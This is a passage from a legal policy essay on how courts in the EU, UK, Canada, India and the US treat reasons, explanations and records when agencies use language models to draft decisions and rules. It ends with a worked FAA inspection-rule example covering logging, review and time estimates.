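EU courts require the institution that adopted a measure to explain its own reasoning in enough detail for the people affected to understand it and for judges to review it. The institution must normally give its reasons with the decision and cannot supply them for the first time in court, much as under *Chenery*. In principle, a model's explanation satisfies this duty only if it sets out reasoning that the institution actually followed.

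For general rules, however, the EU's courts accept a short account of the situation and the aims. When the European Union postponed part of its AI Act in July 2026, it justified the delay in a single recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law. The EU's reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were late and that keeping the original date would significantly raise costs. Article 296 requires reasons for legislation as well as administrative decisions, whereas the US Congress does not have to explain a statute. But a US agency that postponed a rule would normally have to support the claim about costs and respond to comments on it. A model could write a recital in seconds, and a court would have little to test in such a short text.

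The United Kingdom has no general duty to give reasons, but there are many exceptions. Some statutes require reasons, and courts require them where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms. In the same year, a court did not require a university funding body to explain its rating of a dental institute's research, because the rating was a matter of academic judgment. A British agency worried about flaws in machine-written reasons may therefore sometimes be free to give none.

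Automation could make reasons easier or harder to give. *Solicitors Journal* asks how officials can explain a decision if they do not understand how the AI's output relates to it. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, is more optimistic in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023). He points out that an automated process can leave a good audit trail, which would help an agency give reasons, and can apply rules consistently. His argument is most convincing for programs that apply fixed rules, since a language model's log may not show what caused its answer.

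Few British judgments exist to test either view. According to Tomlinson and McGurk's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, the government's public register lists more than 100 uses of AI and similar tools, but very few disputes about them have reached a full decision. In one of the rare cases about an automated system, the department argued that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operations. *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, by Tomlinson and Thomas, warns that public bodies may keep adding systems that they later find unlawful. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has called automated decision-making arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". It plans to consider new legislation, but Tomlinson and McGurk expect that to take several years.

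### Holding an agency to its word

British courts give more protection than US courts to people who relied on what an agency told them. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, a court can sometimes make a public body keep a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman and several other patients a home for life, then decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because the authority had no overriding reason to break it. A US court would usually ask only whether the agency had considered the patients' reliance.

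The doctrine also covers some tax advice. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), an English court accepted that taxpayers could hold the revenue authority to a clear and unqualified assurance if they had disclosed all the relevant facts. The photographer whom a chatbot misinformed about MBA tuition would therefore have a better argument in England than under *Merrill*. The revenue authority could respond that a chatbot is not authorized to give binding assurances, or that a disclaimer under every reply makes the assurance qualified.

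Australian law is less generous. Pintarich tried to add an estoppel claim on appeal, but the court refused because he had not raised it at trial. Kerr agreed with the refusal, though he thought the new arguments had potential merit.

### What a person may learn about the machine

European data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had given her a poor credit score. Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score, told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

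In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit a company had scored had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by an Austrian court had thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and other scores from the same period so that she could check the calculation. The Court said that a complicated formula alone would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the process, the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. For a credit score, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

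In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit the question to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

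The words "actually applied" are a problem for an agency that uses a language model, because the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its recommendation. The Court's suggestion of showing how different data would change the result offers a better method. Suppose a benefits agency's model recommends refusing a disability claim in 18 of 20 runs. Staff add a missing medical report, and the model now recommends refusal in only 3 of 20. The agency can tell the claimant that the recommendation depended largely on the missing report, because it has measured the effect.

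If the file contains 200 facts, using this method to test each one 20 times takes 4,000 runs and still would not show which combinations of facts matter. The agency also has to choose what to vary, so it may never test the phrase that changed the result.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, a category the Court of Justice interpreted broadly in an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023). Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By analogy, an agency might not avoid the duty by having an official approve nearly everything a model recommends. But the right concerns individuals' personal data, so an airline could not use it to challenge an inspection interval.

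### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives rights to some people when both a human and a machine were involved in a decision about them. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Unlike the APA, Article 86 therefore expressly requires an agency to disclose the machine's role.

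*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out several conditions for the right under Article 86. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply if other EU law already provides the same right. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A disability claimant could therefore qualify, but a commenter who wants to know whether a model drafted a regulation's recitals probably could not.

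It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The AI Act has generally applied since August 2, 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But the same amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027. An agency could argue that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and that no Annex III system legally counts as one until then. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that the EU would have postponed Article 86 expressly if it had wanted to. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the article is in a separate chapter on monitoring and enforcement, which somewhat supports the claimant. The agency's argument fits the wording slightly better, so until December 2027 a claimant would be safer also relying on data protection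 law.

### When the written reasons are what the court reviews

Canadian courts begin with the agency's written reasons. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed an official's decision to cancel the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to two Russian spies, and restated how judges should review administrative decisions. Judges should examine both the result and the reasoning. If an agency has to give reasons, judges may not uphold its decision just because someone could have justified the result, or fill a serious gap with reasons of their own. The agency must also explain departures from its past practice and give fuller reasons when the consequences for a person are severe.

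The Canadian Court also expects a decision-maker to deal with the main arguments people have raised. If the reasons don't address them, a court may doubt that the decision-maker was "actually alert and sensitive to the matter". If a model wrote the reasons, the fact that they address the arguments doesn't show that the decision-maker considered them, and the same is true of replies to comments. But a court that reads the reasons closely will still find many of the model's mistakes. If a visa refusal relies on the applicant having no family at home, and the file lists two children there, the refusal is probably unreasonable whether a person or a model wrote it.

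The Federal Court of Canada came close to adopting the text-only view in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A work permit applicant objected that the immigration department had used Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and can produce standard wording for refusals. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, although the department describes Chinook as an ordinary processing tool. He held that the refusal's validity depended on its reasonableness, regardless of whether the department had used AI.

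The ruling is limited because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. An applicant who could prove that the officer had adopted a generated refusal without reading it might argue that the process was unfair even if the reasons were good. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada treated a junior officer's notes as the reasons for a senior officer's decision because nobody had given any others. A court could similarly treat a model's notes as an agency's reasons, and the agency would then have to defend everything in them, including any parts its officer had not read.

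### Three judgments that did not exist

Indian law requires officials to give reasons for decisions that harm someone. In *Kranti Associates* (2010), the Supreme Court of India warned that "rubber-stamp reasons" are no substitute for a valid decision-making process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that this duty applies to administrative decisions no matter what technology assisted them.

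In October 2025, the Bombay High Court reviewed a tax assessment that contained apparently machine-made errors. KMG Wires, a private company, had declared an income of about 31 million rupees. The tax authority assessed it at 279 million, mainly by adding 227 million for loans from the company's directors. The assessing officer included the balance of the loans at the start of the year in the calculation and cited three court decisions to justify this. The court found that none of these decisions existed, in an order reproduced in Taxheal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025). According to the company's lawyer, several High Courts had ruled the other way.

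The officer had also added 22 million rupees for purchases from a supplier, saying that the supplier had not answered a request for information. The supplier had actually sent a reply of about 100 pages almost three weeks before the assessment.

The tax authority's lawyer admitted both errors. The authority had already issued a correction for the false citations, and the lawyer argued that the addition for the loans was still right. The judges set aside the whole assessment for breach of natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure. They had ample grounds without the citations, because the officer had ignored the supplier's evidence and had never warned the company about the addition for the loans or shown it the calculation. The case does not, therefore, establish that one invented precedent makes an assessment void.

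Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer* and ThePrint both describe the three decisions as AI-generated. The judges, however, did not find that the officer had used AI, though they warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results. They thought the officer was responsible for showing where the decisions had come from, whereas Judge Cooper drew his own inference in *Hennepin County v. HHS*.

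The judges ordered a new assessment, with a hearing and at least seven days' notice of any judgments the officer planned to cite. The company's lawyers could then look up each case before the officer relied on it, which would cost much less than a lawsuit.

### Questions US courts have not reached

These rulings do not bind US judges, and some depend on statutes with no US equivalent. They are still useful where US courts have little precedent, as when an agency wants to disown a letter that a model wrote and nobody read. Kerr's approach suits US law better than the Australian majority's. A court can largely apply the *Bennett v. Spear* test for final agency action by looking at outward facts. Under the majority's approach, an agency would also have to offer evidence of what its official was thinking. The 1941 *Morgan* decision usually stops challengers from obtaining such evidence, and a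 court would have good reason not to let the agency use it only when it helps the agency's case. Even so, under *Merrill*, a letter that promised something the statute forbids would probably not bind the agency.

Federal purchasing may be one of the first areas where a US court must decide whether a decision needs a human mind. Purchasing law presumes that a person will do the core of the evaluation, according to a contribution summarised in Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*. A company that lost a contract after a model scored its bid could argue that nobody had evaluated the bid.

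*Haghshenas* supports Jones and Ünel's prediction about US courts, but only where a person made the decision. It therefore offers little guidance on how courts would treat a flawless preamble that no official read.

In individual cases, the APA already requires an agency that denies a written application to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". Those grounds are hard to state if the agency simply followed a model's recommendation. A US court could borrow from *Dun & Bradstreet* and ask the agency which facts would have changed the result, since an applicant needs to know that to respond. *Vermont Yankee* would make it harder for the court to require, as Article 86 does, that the agency disclose the model's role.

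US courts could adopt the Bombay judges' approach to suspicious citations without much new law. A judge can already order an agency to complete its administrative record by adding every study it cites. If the agency could not produce a study, it would have to explain where the citation came from, and the challenger would not have to prove that a model invented it.

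## What an agency would have to do and keep on file

An agency can tell a court where a suspicious citation came from only if someone recorded how staff produced the text. Federal policy requires agencies to test and document some uses of AI. Whether that policy covers drafting a rule depends on how officials use the model's output.

### The White House memo on high-impact AI

The main instrument is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. It urges agencies to adopt AI faster but imposes seven minimum practices on "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety.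 A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

Before using such a tool, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. An independent reviewer inside the agency must examine the assessment, and an accountable official must sign it. While using the tool, the agency must monitor its performance, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer affected people a human review or appeal, and give the public a way to comment on the tool. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and they must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

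The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from traffic control to decisions about benefits. Drafting rules is not among them, but an unlisted use is still high-impact if it meets the memo's general definition. The FAA's inspection rule binds airlines and affects safety. If officials adopt an interval of 500 flights mainly because a model recommended it, the model's output is a principal basis for the rule. If engineers choose the interval and the model turns their notes into paragraphs, the output probably isn't a principal basis. A model's summary of the comments is harder to classify, because it can determine which objections officials consider.

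In practice, the agency classifies its own uses. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must justify the decision in writing, but the memo does not require a written justification for uses outside the list. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so an airline could not sue the FAA merely for skipping the impact assessment.

OMB does not appear to have issued a memo specifically on writing rules with AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is about buying language models. Another memo, from October 2025, adds time pressure by setting presumptive deadlines of 28 days for deregulatory actions that need a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face, according to the National Law Review.

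### What staff may delete

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains which prompts and outputs agencies must keep. A prompt or output is likely to be a federal record if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business. Results the agency never acts on and rough drafts nobody circulates probably are not records. Staff may destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists.

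These rules would let an official hide how unstable a model's recommendation was. The official could repeat a request until the model produced a draft recommending 1,000 flights, then delete the other drafts. Those drafts are probably not federal records, so deleting them would not break the Federal Records Act. The National Archives limited its guidance to that statute. A court might still expect the drafts in the administrative record or as evidence in a lawsuit, but by then they may no longer exist.

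The U.S. Army has a stricter policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells those responsible for AI systems to retain prompts and AI-generated content as official records and to capture each iteration, which would preserve every draft.

### Advice from the Administrative Conference

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) issued a general statement on AI in 2020. ACUS expected AI to lower costs and make decisions more consistent, but was concerned that AI would displace human judgment. In 2023, it recommended ways to use algorithms to find outdated or redundant rules and faulty cross-references. It has since advised agencies on using AI in enforcement, as described in The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*. None of this guidance gives agencies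 a procedure for drafting a new rule with a language model.

A June 2026 recommendation in *Adoption of Recommendations* advises agencies on using preambles to explain how they determined their legal authority, evaluated the record and reached their policy decisions. If a model writes the preamble, the agency also needs evidence that its officials did that work. ACUS may say more about comments, since in April 2026 it was looking for a consultant on how agencies process them (Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026)).

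### A ban, close supervision or wider use

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry (2026) argues that checking a record compiled by a model, and looking for what the model missed, would probably take longer than having experts compile the record themselves. Skerry also argues that agencies have plenty of ideas for rules, and that the main obstacle is opposition from companies and politicians. Since agencies use AI anyway, Public Citizen proposes as a fallback that they label every document AI helped to produce, test their tools before use, consult staff unions and publish comparisons of AI with human work. The comparisons would be especially valuable because Skerry has no measurements of how long checking takes.

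Ascher accepts in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that models could do a lot of substantive work, but wants agencies to generate only as much text as their staff have time to check. Reviewers should see the prompts as well as the output so they can spot leading questions. An agency could test how well a model summarises comments by running it on an old rulemaking and comparing the results with what staff found at the time. Ascher is very sceptical of plans to automate most of the work on a rule, and does not suggest that courts could enforce these principles.

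The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's case for using a tool is strongest when the task is searching existing regulations, where the tool can show staff which sections to examine first. A false alarm at that stage wastes a lawyer's time but doesn't change anyone's legal position. This is compatible with much of Skerry's argument, which is more persuasive about building a factual record than about finding a faulty cross-reference.

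Virginia has tried this kind of search. In July 2025, its governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of the state's regulations and guidance to find conflicts with statutes, duplication and needlessly complex wording. Reeve Bull, who ran the state's Office of Regulatory Management, has argued for wider use of AI, citing Virginia's experience. The state reported that it had cut more than 25% of its regulatory requirements and was saving residents over $1.2 billion a year. But it was already reporting those results, from a programme that began in 2022, when it announced the AI review. They show what a determined office can do, but are little evidence of what the software added.

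An agency has to turn whichever approach it prefers into instructions for staff. The legal scholar Amit Haim has argued for an "internal law" of algorithms, made up of agencies' own rules and supervision. OMB's memo calls for every agency to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, which could include such rules. A useful policy would specify who decides what, and in which order.

### Revising the inspection rule

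Suppose that since 2016 the FAA has required airlines to inspect a part every 1,000 flights. New tests show cracks in a common alloy after 600 flights, and the agency wants to use a language model to help revise the rule.

Before anyone chooses a number, staff look up the FAA's earlier positions. The model searches old rules, preambles and letters, using two differently worded requests. A lawyer opens the original of every document it finds and checks that the FAA has not withdrawn it. One of these documents is the 2016 interpretation that training landings do not count. Staff also ask airlines what investments they have made based on the current interval, and learn that several regional carriers have signed ten-year maintenance contracts.

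Engineers then analyse the tests. The model writes a program that calculates crack growth, and the engineers check its assumptions, run it for 300, 500 and 1,000 flights, and file the code. The official in charge chooses 500 and writes a two-page decision memo explaining why 500 is better than the alternatives, whether training landings will now count, and why the safety benefit outweighs the cost to airlines with long contracts.

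The official should write this memo without the model and date it before the model drafts anything. The memo is the best evidence that a person made the decision, and writing it is the step most likely to expose a weak argument. It also shows that the agency knew it was changing its position. If courts accepted Phillips and Moffa's proposal, the FAA could also use the memo to defend the rule.

The model now drafts the proposal and its preamble from the memo, the test reports and the earlier positions. Its instructions require a page reference for every factual claim and a separate list of any reasons not in the memo. The official adopts or deletes each reason on that list. Software confirms that every cited study exists, and a staff member opens each one to check whether it supports the claim. The FAA publishes the tests and the code with the proposal, lists the earlier positions it has found,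 and asks for comments on all three intervals.

Text-matching software sets aside 98,000 of the 100,000 comments as exact copies. Staff read the rest, and the model groups them into 130 points with links to the originals. One point comes from the engineer's letter about the alloy that cracked after 450 flights. FAA engineers confirm that some aircraft use this alloy, and they shorten the interval for those aircraft to 400 flights. The FAA probably doesn't need a second round of comments, because it had already asked for comments on intervals from 300 to 1,000 flights.

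For each of the 130 points, staff write their conclusion in a sentence or two before the model drafts a reply. A lawyer and an engineer who did not write the prompts then review the final preamble alongside the prompts and the decision memo. Before signing the rule, the head of the agency reads a page on the strongest objections and the memo, which the official has updated to cover the second alloy.

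### What the log contains

For each request, the FAA's system records the date, the user, the exact model version, its settings and standing instructions, the prompt, the attached documents and every output, including those from repeated runs. Staff add the edited text with their changes marked, the reviewer's name, and a note of what the reviewer checked and rejected. The outputs matter more than the version number, because the vendor may withdraw that version before a lawsuit begins.

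An agency can log all of this and still explain very little. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten questions that a reader should be able to answer from the record of a decision. Besides obvious ones, such as who decided, on what evidence and under which rule, they include some that are easier to forget: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, and whether anyone could repeat it. The FAA should therefore state in its memo that the 500-flight interval depends on which alloys airlines use, and that the decision does not show the interval is safe for other parts.

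To test how well software can check such records, Brandes planted one defect in each of 164 copies of three invented records. The standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record with nothing written under the claim, the rule or the limits. Brandes's additional checks can catch many of these gaps, but a false record can pass them all, because nothing in the record shows whether it is true. To find out, somebody has to compare it with the cited evidence or with a second record that the decision-maker does not control.

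The FAA can create that second record by having the system save every request automatically and giving the records office custody of the files. Officials then could not delete drafts they disliked. They could still use personal accounts, so the agency would need to forbid that, though the ban would be hard to enforce.

### How much of the saving survives

None of the proposals measures how long it takes to write a rule this way. The figures below are rough assumptions for the FAA example and exclude the time to run the crack tests.

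| Task | Hours without a model | Hours with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier positions and who relied on them | 120 | 40 |
| Analysing tests and comparing intervals | 300 | 240 |
| Choosing the interval and writing the memo | 60 | 60 |
| Drafting the proposal and final rule | 240 | 50 |
| Reading comments and deciding how to answer | 200 | 140 |
| Drafting replies | 100 | 20 |
| Checking facts, citations and replies | 60 | 110 |
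| Senior and legal review | 80 | 100 |
| Maintaining the log | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,160** | **780** |

The 110 hours of checking allow 20 minutes for each of 200 factual claims and 130 replies. Checking takes longer than it would without a model because the checkers did not write the text, so they cannot rely on remembering where a claim came from.

On these assumptions, the model saves 380 hours, or about 33%. That is a little over a third of the 93% cut in human work that DOGE promised in its slides. Most of the saving comes from drafting. To reach 93%, people would have to spend far less time on analysis, decisions and comments, which is the work that best shows the agency met its duties.

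An agency could also use the estimate to test Skerry's objection. In the estimate, the model saves 470 hours on searching, analysis, drafting and comments, and adds 90 hours of checking, review and record-keeping. It would save no time overall if the added work grew to 470 hours, about five times the estimate. That could happen if the model's first draft were so unreliable that staff had to rebuild the record. An agency could find out by timing a few rules prepared with the model and a few prepared without it.

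On these figures, the Transportation Department's 30-day target looks less extreme than its 20-minute draft. About 500 of the 780 hours come before the proposal goes to the White House. Three people working full time could do that work in a month if the tests were already complete and the airlines answered quickly. But writing the draft faster would barely change the date, because it takes only about 30 of those hours.

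### Telling the public

Agencies rarely volunteer how they use models, so outsiders have gone to court to find out. Skerry cites an October 2025 lawsuit by the National Student Legal Defense Network to make the Education Department disclose its use of AI in rulemaking. The group suspected that the department had used AI to review and answer comments. Experts at a July 2026 panel warned that using AI to cut regulations could expose agencies to greater legal risk, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

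Disclosure has drawbacks for the agency. It gives challengers something to attack, and a judge or member of the public who distrusts AI may think less of a sound rule. It could also make officials less candid in their prompts, the same concern that supports the privilege for internal deliberations. And readers would soon learn very little from Public Citizen's label for every document made "in whole or in part by AI", because a document would carry the same label whether AI had corrected a comma or recommended an interval.

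A short statement of what the model did would be more informative. The FAA could name the model it used to search for earlier positions, group comments and draft the preamble, and state that its engineers chose the intervals and its staff checked every citation. It could publish the prompts that produced evidence or sorted comments, and keep the other prompts in the log. ACUS suggested a similar compromise in its June 2026 recommendations, under which an agency that withholds advice from another agency should still explain the main insights it drew from that advice.

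The statement would take minutes to write for a rule prepared this carefully, and it would probably help the FAA in court. The statement would be most awkward for an agency whose officials had let the model choose the interval, because they would have to either admit that or publish a false one.

The FAA should include the statement in the proposal, along with its plans for sorting the comments, so that airlines still have a chance to point out anything the model missed.
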